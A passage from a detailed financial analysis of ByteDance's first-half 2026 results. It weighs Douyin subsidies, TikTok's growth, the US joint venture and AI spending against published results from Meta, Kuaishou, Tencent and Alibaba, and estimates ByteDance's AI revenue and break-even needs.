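The nearest figure is for 2025, when Douyin's support measures, including waived commissions and cheaper insurance for returned goods, saved merchants more than 25 billion yuan in ten months, according to the technology site DoNews. At that rate, six months of support cost about 15 billion yuan. Support would have had to reach about 28 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 to add $1 billion to the shortfall. That would be a big increase, but not an absurd one for a company missing its sales targets.

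### Subsidies in local services

Douyin competes with the Chinese company Meituan in local services. *抖省省诞生7个月* (周, 2026) reports that customers bought 500 billion to 550 billion yuan of Douyin's vouchers in the first half. The investment bank Nomura had estimated 551 billion yuan, up 44%, but an insider said the real figure was lower.

In 2025 ByteDance typically paid for discounts worth 3% of restaurant sales, and up to 7.5% on big promotion days. After a reorganisation in 2026, it cut the usual rate for restaurants to between 0.6% and 1%, while the rate for other shops and services stayed at around 3%.

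In February ByteDance also launched a separate discount app, Doushengsheng (抖省省), and promoted it heavily from April. Its discounts were usually 3% to 5%, but in May and June customers could combine them with Douyin's own discounts to get as much as 7% off. Daily users rose from 4 million in March to 20 million in June. ByteDance began to cut these subsidies on 1 July and raised commissions two weeks later, so the first half includes the most expensive part of the campaign and none of the higher commissions.

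Nomura's growth rate implies sales of about 383 billion yuan in the first half of 2025. If subsidies averaged 3% of sales then, they cost 11.5 billion yuan, and would have reached about 15 billion a year later had they grown in line with group revenue. An average of 4% in 2026 would have cost 20 billion to 22 billion yuan and added $0.6 billion to $0.8 billion to the shortfall, while an average of 2% would have reduced the shortfall by $0.5 billion to $0.6 billion. The lower rate seems somewhat more likely, because restaurants bring in much of the sales and their subsidies fell the most. According to one regional estimate, the new app accounts for only 10% to 30% of the vouchers customers used.

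The price war in food delivery is a poor explanation for ByteDance's lower profit, because food delivery is a different business. 周 describes that war as a trap for Meituan that gave Douyin an opening to win voucher customers in 2025. Doushengsheng launched with vouchers only. Meituan didn't match the new app's subsidies in the second quarter of 2026, and its operating margin on in-store services returned to 30%. That recovery makes a ruinous price war over vouchers between the two companies unlikely.

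### TikTok's growing share of revenue

TikTok Shop's sales grew by nearly 70% in 2025, and its US sales by 108%, according to KrASIA. In Brazil, sales reportedly multiplied about 25 times in the first three months. Such growth is expensive when a company has to recruit merchants and attract shoppers in a new country. Each additional dollar of revenue from ads between videos takes little extra work. So ByteDance's overall margin could fall simply because a larger share of its revenue now comes from shopping, which is less profitable than advertising.

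The effect of such a shift is easy to calculate if each business keeps its old margin:

fall in group margin = rise in overseas share × (margin in China − margin overseas)

If revenue in China grew by 20%, the overseas share of total revenue rose by five to six percentage points. TikTok's margin isn't public, but if it is 10 points below that of the Chinese business, this shift lowered group profit by about $0.7 billion. If the gap is 20 points, the reduction was about $1.4 billion.

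A gap could not be big enough to explain the whole shortfall. It would have to exceed 90 points, which means TikTok would have been losing more than 40 cents on each dollar of revenue. But KrASIA's sources say TikTok made a "substantial" profit in 2025, helped by growth in its shopping business.

TikTok's own margin may also have fallen as it expanded, though no outlet has reported this. Each percentage point of decline would have cost ByteDance about $0.4 billion.

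### The US joint venture

In January 2026 ByteDance sold 80% of TikTok's US data-security business to an American-controlled joint venture but kept the company that earns TikTok's US revenue, according to Dong. Sacra puts ByteDance's remaining stake at 19.9%. Affiliates of ByteDance's existing investors hold 30.1%, and new investors hold 50%. The American software company Oracle oversees the storage of US users' data, and TikTok must retrain its recommendation software on that data.

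Because ByteDance kept the revenue-earning company, US advertising and shopping revenue presumably still counts towards the $120 billion. The effect on costs is less clear, since the joint venture may have taken on some staff and computing costs but ByteDance probably has to pay it for the work. Running separate systems for one country is also likely to cost more than running shared ones, at least at first.

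Sacra adds that ByteDance should receive about half or more of TikTok's US profit, through licence fees and its stake. If outside investors receive the other half, ByteDance loses up to $0.5 billion for every $1 billion of that profit. This could have contributed to the lower profit, but it can't be the main explanation. For it to account for even the smallest shortfall, TikTok would have needed a US profit of more than $12 billion in six months, about a third of ByteDance's entire overseas revenue.

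According to KrASIA's sources, ByteDance told shareholders in the spring that higher technology spending and the new joint venture would keep its net margin under pressure. The sources didn't say how much each would contribute.

The sale could also have raised first-half profit. A company that sells a business for more than its value in the accounts records the difference as a gain, and this sale took place in January. None of the articles about the half-year mentions a gain or a loss. If the $20 billion does include a gain, ByteDance's ordinary business earned less than that, which leaves a larger fall to explain.

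### Moonton

ByteDance signed an agreement on 20 March to sell Moonton, the maker of *Mobile Legends: Bang Bang*, to Saudi Arabia's Savvy Games for more than $6 billion. A seller normally records the gain when the buyer takes control, rather than at signing. In March the deal still needed regulatory approvals, according to *ByteDance to Sell Moonton Holdings* (2026), a notice from Skadden, the law firm that advised ByteDance.

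The $20 billion shouldn't include any gain from ByteDance's sale of its gaming unit, Moonton, to Saudi Arabia's Savvy, because the sale did not close within the half-year. China's market regulator finished its review only on 29 October (Yicai Global, *Saudi Arabia’s Savvy Games Gets Nod to Buy ByteDance’s Gaming Unit*). That review was just one of the regulatory steps (TechNode, *ByteDance’s sale of Moonton to Saudi Arabia’s Savvy clears Chinese antitrust review*, 2026), and other conditions remained (杨, *字节跳动出售沐瞳科技获市场监管总局批准，交易价格超 60 亿美元*, 2026).

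ByteDance bought Moonton in 2021 at a valuation of about $4 billion. If ByteDance still values Moonton at that amount in its accounts, the sale will add about $2 billion to pre-tax profit in a later period. Anyone comparing that later profit with the $20 billion will need to subtract the gain first.

### Exchange rates and tax

The yuan's rise against the dollar increases the dollar value of any profit ByteDance earns in yuan. KrASIA converted at about 7.25 yuan to the dollar in 2024, and ITHome used about 6.73 in September 2026, so the yuan gained roughly 8% over the two years. If it gained 5% between the two half-years and ByteDance earned all its profit in yuan, a fall of 1% to 9.9% in dollars would be a fall of 6% to 14% in yuan.

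A stronger yuan also makes imported chips and foreign rent cheaper for a company that earns mostly yuan, which helps the margin. It could cause a loss by lowering the yuan value of any dollars that ByteDance's Chinese companies hold, but there are no reports of this.

Tax is an unlikely explanation too. If ByteDance normally pays 20%, its rate would have had to rise to at least 39% to produce the shortfall. A change that large would probably have come up in the leaks.

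### How far the attribution to AI holds

The high estimates for Douyin's slowdown, local services and TikTok's growing share add up to $3.7 billion, about two-fifths of the largest estimate of the shortfall and three-fifths of the smallest. The three effects are unlikely to all be at the top of their ranges, so AI probably explains more than half of the shortfall. This assumes that AI spending caused the rest, but an unreported cost, such as a large legal settlement, could have caused some of it.

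There is also some direct evidence that AI spending reduced profit. The warning to shareholders listed technology spending first. Depreciation of AI equipment accounts for an estimated $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion of the shortfall, and ByteDance was also paying more for AI staff. CnTechPost's *ByteDance 2025 profit plunges over 70% as AI spending surges* reports a March drive to recruit more than 7,000 interns, with a focus on AI and research. It also reports that staff working on the Doubao models receive "virtual" shares, which ByteDance had begun to buy back at $13.08 each, up from $10.

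The reported fall in profit, $0.2 billion to $2.2 billion, is much smaller than the shortfall, so many different factors could explain it. Profit might have risen without the extra AI depreciation. It might also have risen if Douyin had met its sales targets, since missing them may have cost $1.1 billion to $2.2 billion. AI spending and Douyin's slowdown could therefore both be causes of the fall.

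In April, Li Liang gave both reasons for what he called a slight dip in operating margin in late 2025, according to Caixin Global. His account deserves some weight because a technology company would much rather tell investors that it is spending heavily on the future than admit that its main business is slowing. Li was describing an earlier period, but growth on Douyin slowed further afterwards, so his explanation probably still applied.

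The Information's three sources had seen newer results than those Li described and may have seen costs that outsiders can't, but it is unclear whether the sources themselves blamed AI. The headline's phrase "weighed down" is still fair because it allows for other causes. Dong's "core driver" claim is plausible but unproven.

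## How other companies fared in the same half-year

Published accounts from other companies make ByteDance's reported results more believable, but also show how easily other costs can be blamed on AI. Meta's revenue and growth almost match ByteDance's, and its costs also grew much faster than its revenue. But legal charges and severance pay accounted for nearly half of the operating profit Meta lost as a result. At Kuaishou, the listed company most like ByteDance, AI was a clear cause of lower profit but not the largest one.

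The table covers January to June 2026, with yuan converted at 6.79 to the dollar, the rate on 30 June. The figures come from Meta's July results (2026), Tencent's *Announcement of the Results* (2026), Kuaishou's *截至2026年6月30日止三個月及六個月的業績公告* (2026) and two quarterly filings by Alibaba. Margins, Alibaba's half-year totals and all the shortfalls below are calculated from those filings.

| Company | Revenue | Net profit | Net margin (a year earlier) | Capital expenditure | Depreciation |
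|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (press reports) | $120 billion, up about 30% | $20 billion, down 1–9.9% | 16.7% (22–24%) | Not reported | Not reported |
| Meta | $117.1 billion, up 30% | $42.6 billion, up 22% | 36.4% (38.9%) | $50.9 billion, up 66% | $12.4 billion, up 50% |
| Tencent | $59.1 billion, up 10% | $16.8 billion, up 10% | 28.4% (28.4%) | $12.5 billion, up 82% | $2.6 billion, up 57% |
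| Alibaba | $75.5 billion, up 6% | $5.3 billion, down 35% | 7.0% (11.5%) | $13.9 billion | $3.4 billion, up 44% |
| Kuaishou | $10.2 billion, up 2% | $0.9 billion, down 32% | 8.7% (13.2%) | About $2.1 billion (calculated) | $0.5 billion, up 87% |

The depreciation figures aren't exactly alike. Meta's includes amortisation, while those for Tencent and Kuaishou leave out leased assets.

### Meta

Meta's net profit rose by 22%, mostly because it recorded a tax benefit of $5.0 billion in the first quarter. Its profit before tax rose by only 4%, to $40.5 billion. If its second-quarter tax rate of 16% had applied to the whole half-year, net profit would have been about $34 billion, 3% less than a year earlier. At the 10% rate it paid in the first half of 2025, it would have risen by 4%.

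Operating profit, which is calculated before tax, is therefore a better guide. Meta's operating costs grew by 46%, compared with an estimated 39% to 43% for ByteDance's total costs. Meta's operating margin fell from 42.3% to 35.6%. At the old margin, its operating profit would have been $49.5 billion instead of $41.6 billion. After tax at 16%, that $7.9 billion shortfall is about $6.6 billion, which is within the $6 billion to $9 billion calculated for ByteDance.

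The next table divides Meta's shortfall by type of cost. Each amount is the increase beyond what 30% growth would have produced, assuming Meta had no comparable legal or severance charges a year earlier.

| Cost | Part of Meta's shortfall, before tax |
|---|---|
| Legal charges | $2.4 billion |
| Share-based pay | $2.0 billion |
| Depreciation and amortisation | $1.6 billion |
| Severance pay | $1.2 billion |
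| Everything else | $0.7 billion |

Depreciation accounts for about a fifth of the total. The estimate for ByteDance, based on a guessed server life and leaked spending plans, was between a sixth and a quarter, so it is at least realistic.

The table probably understates what AI cost Meta, because slower growth in other costs offset some of it. Research and development costs rose by 57%, or $6.6 billion more than if they had grown in line with revenue. Marketing and sales costs rose by only 11%, which offset $1.1 billion of that. But even Meta doesn't publish a total for AI. It divides its results between its apps and Reality Labs, the unit that makes headsets and smart glasses, and both include AI costs. Reality Labs lost about as much as a year earlier, so it doesn't explain the lower margin.

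Sharma and Kyal (2026) write in their *Meta postQ* headline that AI costs weighed on profitability in Meta's second quarter, while Ortutay (2026) blames legal expenses and severance. Both explanations are reasonable. Operating profit fell by $1.7 billion, but it would have risen by 9% without $3.6 billion of legal and severance charges. Those charges account for only about half of the drop in operating margin, which fell from 43% to 31% and would still have fallen to 37% without them.

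This matters for ByteDance because its reported fall in profit is also small. If Meta were private and its results had leaked, one insider could have blamed AI spending for the fall and another could have blamed legal costs, and both would have been partly right.

Meta's figures also cast doubt on how much of ByteDance's shortfall AI can explain. Meta's capital expenditure was more than three times the $15 billion ByteDance would have spent under its May plan. Yet without the legal and severance charges, Meta's shortfall was $4.3 billion before tax, which is less than ByteDance's even though ByteDance's is after tax. ByteDance may have spent more than planned or rented much more computing power, or causes other than AI may have mattered more. Timing may also explain part of the difference, since Meta was already spending heavily in early 2025 and a year-on-year comparison shows only the increase.

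The spending has had a much larger effect on Meta's cash. Its free cash flow, the cash left from the business after capital expenditure, was $784 million in the second quarter, although net profit was $15.8 billion. Meta borrowed $24.9 billion in the half-year and bought back no shares, after spending $22.9 billion on buybacks a year earlier.

### Kuaishou

Kuaishou earns money much as Douyin does, from advertising, live broadcasts and online shopping, and its Kling model competes with ByteDance's Seedance in video generation. Kuaishou's first-half net profit fell by 32% to 6.06 billion yuan, "partly dragged down" by AI investment, according to The Standard's *Kuaishou's profit down 32pc in H1 as AI investment weighs* (2026). Outsiders can check that explanation because the company's filing lists costs by type.

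| Cost, in billions of yuan | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing and related taxes | 20.5 | 23.1 | +2.6 |
| Promotion and marketing | 19.3 | 19.3 | 0.0 |
| Staff | 8.9 | 8.8 | −0.1 |
| Bandwidth and server hosting | 2.8 | 3.4 | +0.6 |
| Depreciation of property and equipment | 1.7 | 3.1 | +1.4 |
| Everything else | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
| Total | 59.2 | 63.8 | +4.6 |

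More than half of the increase came from revenue sharing, the money that Kuaishou passes on to partners such as the people who broadcast on its app. Kuaishou links the second-quarter rise in these costs to higher revenue, but that can't be the whole reason for the half-year rise, because the costs grew by 13% and revenue by only 2%. Kuaishou must have passed on a larger share of its revenue or paid more tax on it.

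Kuaishou's depreciation and hosting costs together rose by 2.0 billion yuan. Not all of that was for AI, but even if all of it had been, AI would have added less to the company's costs than revenue sharing did. A leak that gave only Kuaishou's profit and mentioned its AI investment would have left out the biggest cost increase.

Kuaishou's research and development costs rose by 35% in the second quarter, mainly because of AI, including the cost of training models, according to its filing. In the same quarter, its depreciation outside cost of sales rose from about 0.3 billion to 1.3 billion yuan. If all of that increase belongs to research and development, it accounts for more than four-fifths of the rise in those costs.

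Kuaishou's AI costs therefore seem to come mostly from machines, whereas at Meta share-based pay contributed more to the shortfall than depreciation did. ByteDance could resemble either company, because it buys servers on a large scale and also competes for expensive researchers. Meta's experience alone is not enough to conclude that pay reduced ByteDance's profit more than equipment did.

Kuaishou's figures are little evidence that data-centre rent is a large hidden cost. Its hosting costs cover only contracts of up to a year, and depreciation on its longer leases rose by only 3%. But Kuaishou was buying a lot of its own equipment, while ByteDance rents most of its data-centre space.

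Kuaishou's announcement reports equipment purchases only for the second quarter, when they came to 5.9 billion yuan. Its balance sheet suggests that it added roughly 14.4 billion yuan of property and equipment over the half-year, including any it had not yet paid for, since the total rose by 11.3 billion yuan after 3.1 billion of depreciation. Most of that cost has not yet been deducted from its profits. According to Dolphin Research's *Kuaishou (Trans)* (2026), management expects AI investment and weak revenue to hold down margins in the second half too.

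Kuaishou's costs rose by only 8%, but it lost nearly a third of its profit because its revenue was almost flat. ByteDance's costs rose about five times as fast, but its profit barely fell because its revenue grew by 30%. If ByteDance's revenue growth slows while its AI costs keep rising, its profit could fall the way Kuaishou's did.

### Tencent and Alibaba

Tencent and Alibaba publish something that neither Meta's accounts nor the ByteDance leak includes, an approximate figure for losses on AI products.

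Tencent reports adjusted operating profit of 75.6 billion yuan for the second quarter, or 86.1 billion without its new AI products. Those products, which include its Hy models and the chatbot Yuanbao, therefore lost 10.5 billion yuan ($1.5 billion). Tencent says adjusted operating profit grew 9% from a year earlier and would have grown 19% without them, which implies that they lost about 3 billion yuan in the year-earlier quarter.

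Tencent's overall profit still rose, mainly because of games and advertising. In the division that includes games, gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service) rose from 60% to 64%, which hid the growing cost of AI. The effect on cash was easier to see, as second-quarter capital expenditure nearly tripled from a year earlier and free cash flow was minus 13.8 billion yuan.

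Alibaba's AI losses were larger. Its AI Labs and Applications unit, which develops the Qwen models and chatbot, lost 13.9 billion yuan between April and June, up from 3.2 billion, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). The company attributes this to investment in AI and the cost of running the Qwen app. The extra loss of 10.6 billion yuan equals 92% of the fall in Alibaba's adjusted operating profit.

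But the extra loss equals only a third of the fall in net profit, which was 31.9 billion yuan. Alibaba also had smaller investment gains, a higher tax bill, a €550 million fine from the European Commission and a 4.5 billion yuan charge because businesses it had bought were worth less than expected. AI's share of the fall ranges from a third to nearly all of it, depending on which measure of profit is used.

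Alibaba's AI unit gives a point of comparison for ByteDance. If the unit's losses grew as fast in the first quarter as in the second, they rose by about $3.1 billion over the half-year. ByteDance's shortfall is $7.5 billion to $11 billion before tax, assuming a 20% tax rate. For AI to explain half of it, ByteDance's extra AI costs would have to be 1.2 to 1.8 times the rise in Alibaba's AI losses, which is easy to believe because ByteDance has more revenue and one of China's most popular AI apps. To explain all of it, they would have to be 2.4 to 3.6 times that rise, which is possible but needs much better evidence. The comparison is crude because Alibaba's figure leaves out its cloud business and is reduced by what the AI unit earns.

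### Why the profits are hard to compare

Net profit can rise while a company's main business is doing badly. Alibaba's net profit nearly doubled in the first quarter, to 23.5 billion yuan, because its investments gained value. Its adjusted profit, which excludes such gains, fell from 29.8 billion yuan to 86 million yuan, according to Alibaba's *Announcement of the March Quarter 2026 Results* (2026). Over the half-year, adjusted profit fell by 67%, almost twice the percentage fall in net profit.

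Food delivery makes Alibaba a particularly poor comparison for ByteDance. Alibaba's sales and marketing costs rose by 17.2 billion yuan in the first quarter, mostly to win customers for fast delivery and users for the Qwen app. Alibaba doesn't say how much it spent on each. ByteDance did not face the same delivery costs, because its local-services business mainly sells vouchers.

Alibaba has also begun to deduct some merchant subsidies from revenue instead of counting them as marketing costs. The change does not affect profit, but it makes revenue growth look weaker. Revenue from merchant fees and advertising fell by 7% in the second quarter, but would have risen by 1% under the old method.

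Alibaba's half-year is also hard to assess because its financial year ends on 31 March, so January to June covers the last quarter of one year and the first quarter of the next. The company reorganised its businesses between those two quarters, and it reported the AI unit's losses separately only in the later one.

Accounting rules also affect reported profit. Tencent and Kuaishou use IFRS, while Meta and Alibaba use American rules. Tencent's results contain a new example of preferred shares reducing profit under IFRS. A private company in which Tencent has a stake became more valuable and had to revalue its preferred shares. Mainly because of this, Tencent recorded a second-quarter loss of 10.0 billion yuan on its stakes in other companies. Its net profit grew by 0.7%, while its adjusted profit, which excludes the revaluation, grew by 9%.

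Alibaba accounts differently for some investors' shares in its subsidiaries, adjusting for them after it calculates net profit, so only the profit left for ordinary shareholders changes. If the $20 billion for ByteDance excludes revaluations, as it probably does, Tencent's and Kuaishou's adjusted profits are the closest equivalents. Tencent's rose by 10%, while Kuaishou's fell by 28.5%. Meta's results don't include an adjusted net profit.

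### Spending and fundraising

Four American technology companies, including Meta, are forecast to make a combined $725 billion or so in capital expenditures in 2026. ByteDance's May plan of $30 billion is about 4% of that, and the $70 billion it later discussed is about 10%. Meta alone expects to spend $130 billion to $145 billion.

The gap is smaller relative to revenue. In the first half, capital expenditure was 43% of revenue at Meta, 21% at Tencent and Kuaishou, and 18% at Alibaba. ByteDance's share would have been 12.5% if it spent half of the May plan, and 29% if it spent half of the $70 billion. The lower figure would be the smallest share of the five, which is odd for a company with such large AI ambitions. ByteDance may have spent more than the May plan by June, or its heavy use of rented data centres may keep its share low.

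The companies fund their AI spending in different ways. Alibaba and Z.ai, a Chinese developer of AI models, have sold shares. A share sale adds no interest, so it doesn't lower net profit, but it leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Kuaishou borrowed, doubling its debt to 27.4 billion yuan in six months, and its net finance costs rose from 78 million to 431 million yuan.

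### ByteDance's value beside Meta's

CapLight estimates that ByteDance is worth $630 billion, 37% of Meta's $1.7 trillion, although ByteDance has slightly more revenue. Lower profit explains part of the gap. ByteDance earned 47% as much as Meta in the first half, or 59% if Meta had paid 16% tax.

Doubling the half-year profits to estimate annual profit puts ByteDance's value at about 16 times its yearly profit and Meta's at about 20 times, or 25 times at the 16% tax rate. If investors valued ByteDance's profit as highly as Meta's, the company would be worth $800 billion to $1 trillion. They have reason to pay less, since ByteDance's shares are hard to sell, it publishes no accounts, and Beijing and Washington can both restrict its business.

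CapLight's value for ByteDance is also less reliable than Meta's market value, because it is based on occasional private deals, while investors trade Meta's shares every day. ByteDance's own option price in September implied a value of about $400 billion, or only 10 times its yearly profit.

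## What the AI spending has earned so far

By July 2026 ByteDance's AI business was bringing in about $4 billion a year, mostly from companies that pay to use its models. No other Chinese developer reports as much, but this is only about a third of what ByteDance would need to cover the yearly depreciation on $30 billion of equipment. AI may earn more indirectly, by improving recommendations and advertising on Douyin and TikTok. An increase of about 3% in the group's revenue would close the gap, and outsiders could easily miss it.

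### Direct and indirect returns

Customers pay ByteDance directly for access to its models through Volcano Engine, for subscriptions, and for video generated with Seedance.

ByteDance launched Doubao Work, an assistant for professional users with paid plans, in June, according to Dong. It can hardly have added anything to first-half revenue. In *字节跳动调整AI业务组织，对豆包、飞书与火山引擎进行重组整合*, 李 (2026) reports that more than nine in ten new customers of Feishu, ByteDance's workplace app, also bought its AI features in the second quarter, but doesn't say how much they paid.

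Some of ByteDance's direct AI business is tiny. The research firm IDC puts the Chinese market for AI in car cockpits at 710 million yuan in the first half, according to Gasgoo's *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026). Volcano Engine's 45% share comes to about $47 million, or 0.04% of ByteDance's revenue.

Graylin, Triolo and colleagues write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that AI use earns little in China, but that customers do pay for video generation. No outlet has reported revenue for Seedance, ByteDance's video model.

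Seedance also brings in advertising. About 128,000 short dramas came out in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 33,000 in all of 2025. More than 95% of the first-quarter dramas were AI-generated. These figures come from 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a summary of a report by the research group Epoch AI. Producers make the dramas cheaply and buy advertisements on Douyin to find an audience. According to one industry insider, AI-drama advertisers spent about 120 million yuan a day on ByteDance's platforms at the peak.

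At that rate they would spend $6.5 billion in a year, more than all of ByteDance's direct AI revenue. The actual total must be lower, because 120 million yuan was a peak. Not all of it would be a return on ByteDance's AI spending either, since some producers use other companies' video models and some would have advertised conventional dramas anyway. But even a fraction of the $6.5 billion would be a large return, and ByteDance would record it as advertising revenue.

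AI may also increase revenue by improving Douyin's recommendations. People may watch for longer if AI helps choose the videos, and merchants may pay more for advertisements if it helps match them to viewers. Any such gains aren't reported as AI revenue. They also can't be identified from the group's overall growth, because its revenue has grown at much the same pace since 2024.

### Why use is not revenue

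Doubao has more than 382 million monthly users and handles more than 180 trillion tokens a day, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026), an August page that credits the newspaper Beijing Youth Daily. A token is a word or part of a word, and AI companies measure and bill usage in tokens.

The first figure counts people who use the Doubao app, while the second, according to 李, is the traffic of the Doubao models from all users as of June. Dividing the traffic by the number of app users gives about 470,000 tokens per person per day, or several novels' worth of text, so most of the traffic probably comes from business customers' software and ByteDance's other apps.

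ByteDance also earns very little per token. Revenue of $4 billion a year is about $11 million a day, or 6 cents per million tokens. ByteDance presumably charges paying customers more than that, because the average includes tokens used by its own apps, which bring in no outside revenue.

Doubao's popularity may even lower profit. Each question requires a chip to compute a new answer, and ByteDance earns nothing from it unless the user subscribes, sees an advertisement or buys something. As free use grows, the company also needs more servers. An extra video view on Douyin, by contrast, costs ByteDance little to deliver and gives it another chance to show an advertisement.

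About 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users paid in 2025, and OpenAI spent $3.9 billion a year answering the rest, or about $4.60 per free user, according to figures from The Information that 张 cites. At that rate, Doubao's users would cost ByteDance about $1.7 billion a year. This estimate is probably too high, since people who open an app only once a month ask fewer questions than weekly users.

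Subscriptions could pay for those answers. If 5% of Doubao's users paid 60 yuan a month, ByteDance would collect about $2 billion a year. The 60 yuan price is an assumption based on two Chinese rivals. MiniMax charges about 55 yuan for its basic video plan, and Z.ai charges about 79 yuan for its chatbot. ChatGPT Plus starts at $20, more than twice the assumed price.

MiniMax's results suggest that consumer AI apps leave little revenue after costs. About 6% of its consumer apps' users paid in the first nine months of 2025, and the apps' gross margin was only 4.7%. Its services for developers and businesses had a gross margin of 69.4%. Given those margins, ByteDance's emphasis on selling model access to companies makes sense.

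### Where the $4 billion figure comes from

In November, EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* put ByteDance's AI revenue at $4 billion but did not name the estimate's publisher, which was almost certainly Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* page lists a report by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho, *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, dated 6 October. It concludes that six Chinese companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The company figures in 张's summary of that report add up to $11 billion for the Chinese firms and $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, the same totals as in the November article.

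ByteDance's $4 billion part of the estimate is even older. 财新网's *字节跳动调整AI业务架构 大模型业务ARR为40亿美元* (2026) reported it on 30 July, when the company split up Feishu. Stanciuc (2026), in *ByteDance tops China's AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao*, attributes the figure to the South China Morning Post and calls it the largest AI revenue any Chinese company has publicly claimed.

Rhodium Group's September study also gives $4 billion for ByteDance, but this hardly confirms the figure. Both research groups probably took it from the July reports, and it probably came from ByteDance originally.

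| Company | Epoch AI | Rhodium Group |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Kuaishou | Not included | $0.2 billion (calculated) |
| Total | $11.0 billion | $10.7 billion |

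Rhodium's company figures are from China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026), and its total is from 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). The Kuaishou figure is the total minus the other six companies' figures.

The sources disagree about what ByteDance's $4 billion includes. According to EconoTimes, it also covers cloud computing and related businesses, while 张 describes it as mainly revenue from model access, excluding some AI business. 张's description is more convincing, because 李's July article gives the number as the revenue of the large-model business, based on average consumption that month. If 张 is right, ByteDance's total direct AI revenue is somewhat higher than $4 billion.

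The $4 billion figure for ByteDance's revenue from its models is *annualised*, meaning it is one month's revenue, about $333 million, multiplied by twelve. IDC puts Volcano Engine's revenue from model access at about $221 million for 2025, or $18 million a month. If monthly revenue rose from that level in December to $333 million in July, the first-half total was between $0.6 billion (growth at a constant percentage rate) and $1.1 billion (growth by the same amount each month). Either is less than 1% of ByteDance's revenue. At a 30% margin, that revenue would have added at most about $0.3 billion to first-half profit before tax, compared with a shortfall of $6 billion to $9 billion after tax.

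张 also reports that ByteDance raised its 2026 model-access target to $4 billion. If the target is for calendar-year revenue, the company would have to average roughly $0.5 billion a month from July to December to meet it, about 50% more than it earned in July.

The American figures are annualised too. Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic?* cites Bloomberg for both, which reported $65 billion for Anthropic in July and $40 billion for OpenAI in August. The two can't strictly be added together because, as You and Bye (2026) point out in *An update on AI's most important number*, Anthropic records the full price as revenue when customers buy through a cloud company, while OpenAI records only its own share. But no change of accounting method could close the gap with ByteDance, whose AI revenue is 4% of the combined $105 billion.

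### A break-even example

How much would ByteDance have to sell to pay for its equipment? The answer depends on how much of each dollar of AI revenue is left after electricity, staff and other running costs:

revenue needed = yearly depreciation ÷ margin before depreciation

The table assumes the equipment lasts five years. The $30 billion is what ByteDance planned in May to spend in 2026, and the $70 billion is the most it later discussed spending.

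| Equipment | Yearly depreciation | Revenue needed at a 30% margin | At 50% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $6 billion | $20 billion | $12 billion | $8.6 billion |
| $70 billion | $14 billion | $47 billion | $28 billion | $20 billion |

At a 50% margin, ByteDance would need three times its July revenue to cover the smaller amount and seven times to cover the larger. If the equipment lasted only three years, those multiples would rise to five and nearly twelve.

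ByteDance hasn't published its margin on AI. The Swiss bank UBS estimates gross margins of 20% to 40% for Chinese companies that sell model access, according to TechNode's *China’s AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (2026). Rhodium's estimates, as reported by 凤凰网, are 18% for MiniMax, 26% for Z.ai, 45% for DeepSeek and 65% for Anthropic. Companies normally deduct the cost of the servers that answer customers when they calculate gross margin, so using these percentages in the formula would count some of the equipment twice. A reasonable guess for the margin before depreciation is therefore 50%.

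Running the machines takes up a relatively small share of revenue. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Researchers' pay, promotion and the cost of serving free users are more likely than operating costs to push the margin below 50%.

At that margin, ByteDance's current $4 billion of annual AI revenue leaves $2 billion, enough to cover depreciation on $10 billion of equipment. It spent at least twice that much on equipment in 2025 alone. Each year's purchases also add to the depreciation on earlier ones. If ByteDance bought $30 billion of equipment every year, its annual depreciation would reach $30 billion after five years, and it would need $60 billion of annual AI revenue to cover it.

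This example is too harsh in one respect, because it assumes AI customers pay for all the servers, including those that improve Douyin and TikTok. If direct sales covered $2 billion of the depreciation on the smaller purchase, $8 billion of extra advertising and shopping revenue could cover the other $4 billion at the same 50% margin. That $8 billion is about 3% of ByteDance's yearly revenue, estimated by doubling the first half, and about a seventh of the revenue it added over the past year.

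For $70 billion of equipment, the extra revenue would have to be $24 billion, or 10% of the total. AI would then account for more than 40% of a year's growth, which is much harder to believe given how quickly TikTok is expanding its shopping business.

### Closed models and Zhang Yiming's rule

ByteDance is the only large Chinese developer that keeps most of its models closed, according to Dong. Customers can use a closed model only through its developer, and ByteDance sells that access mostly through its own cloud. Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek have released models that anyone with enough computing power can download and run.

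Z.ai's experience supports ByteDance's approach. On 26 August, Z.ai released its GLM 5.3 Flash model for download and listed it on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between models. Within 20 days, 26 other companies were offering it there, eight of them at lower prices. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22%. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models, according to an estimate that 张 also takes from the Epoch AI report.

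The drawback is that developers can't easily try ByteDance's models elsewhere, build on them or spread them abroad. Chinese models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from about 20% in June 2025 to 48% a year later, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Evli. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese companies made six of the ten most used models at one point in mid-July, but does not name ByteDance among them. However, OpenRouter ranks models by how much they are used there, so a company that sells through its own cloud will rank low however good its models are.

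The better evidence of a lag comes from The Information's September report. In Dong's account, ByteDance had fallen behind its Chinese rivals over the previous few months, after they released cheap models that nearly matched the world's best at coding and carrying out tasks for users, but its Seedance was among the world's leading video models. This is a news outlet's judgement, not a test result, and it predates the autumn's releases, so ByteDance's standing in December is uncertain.

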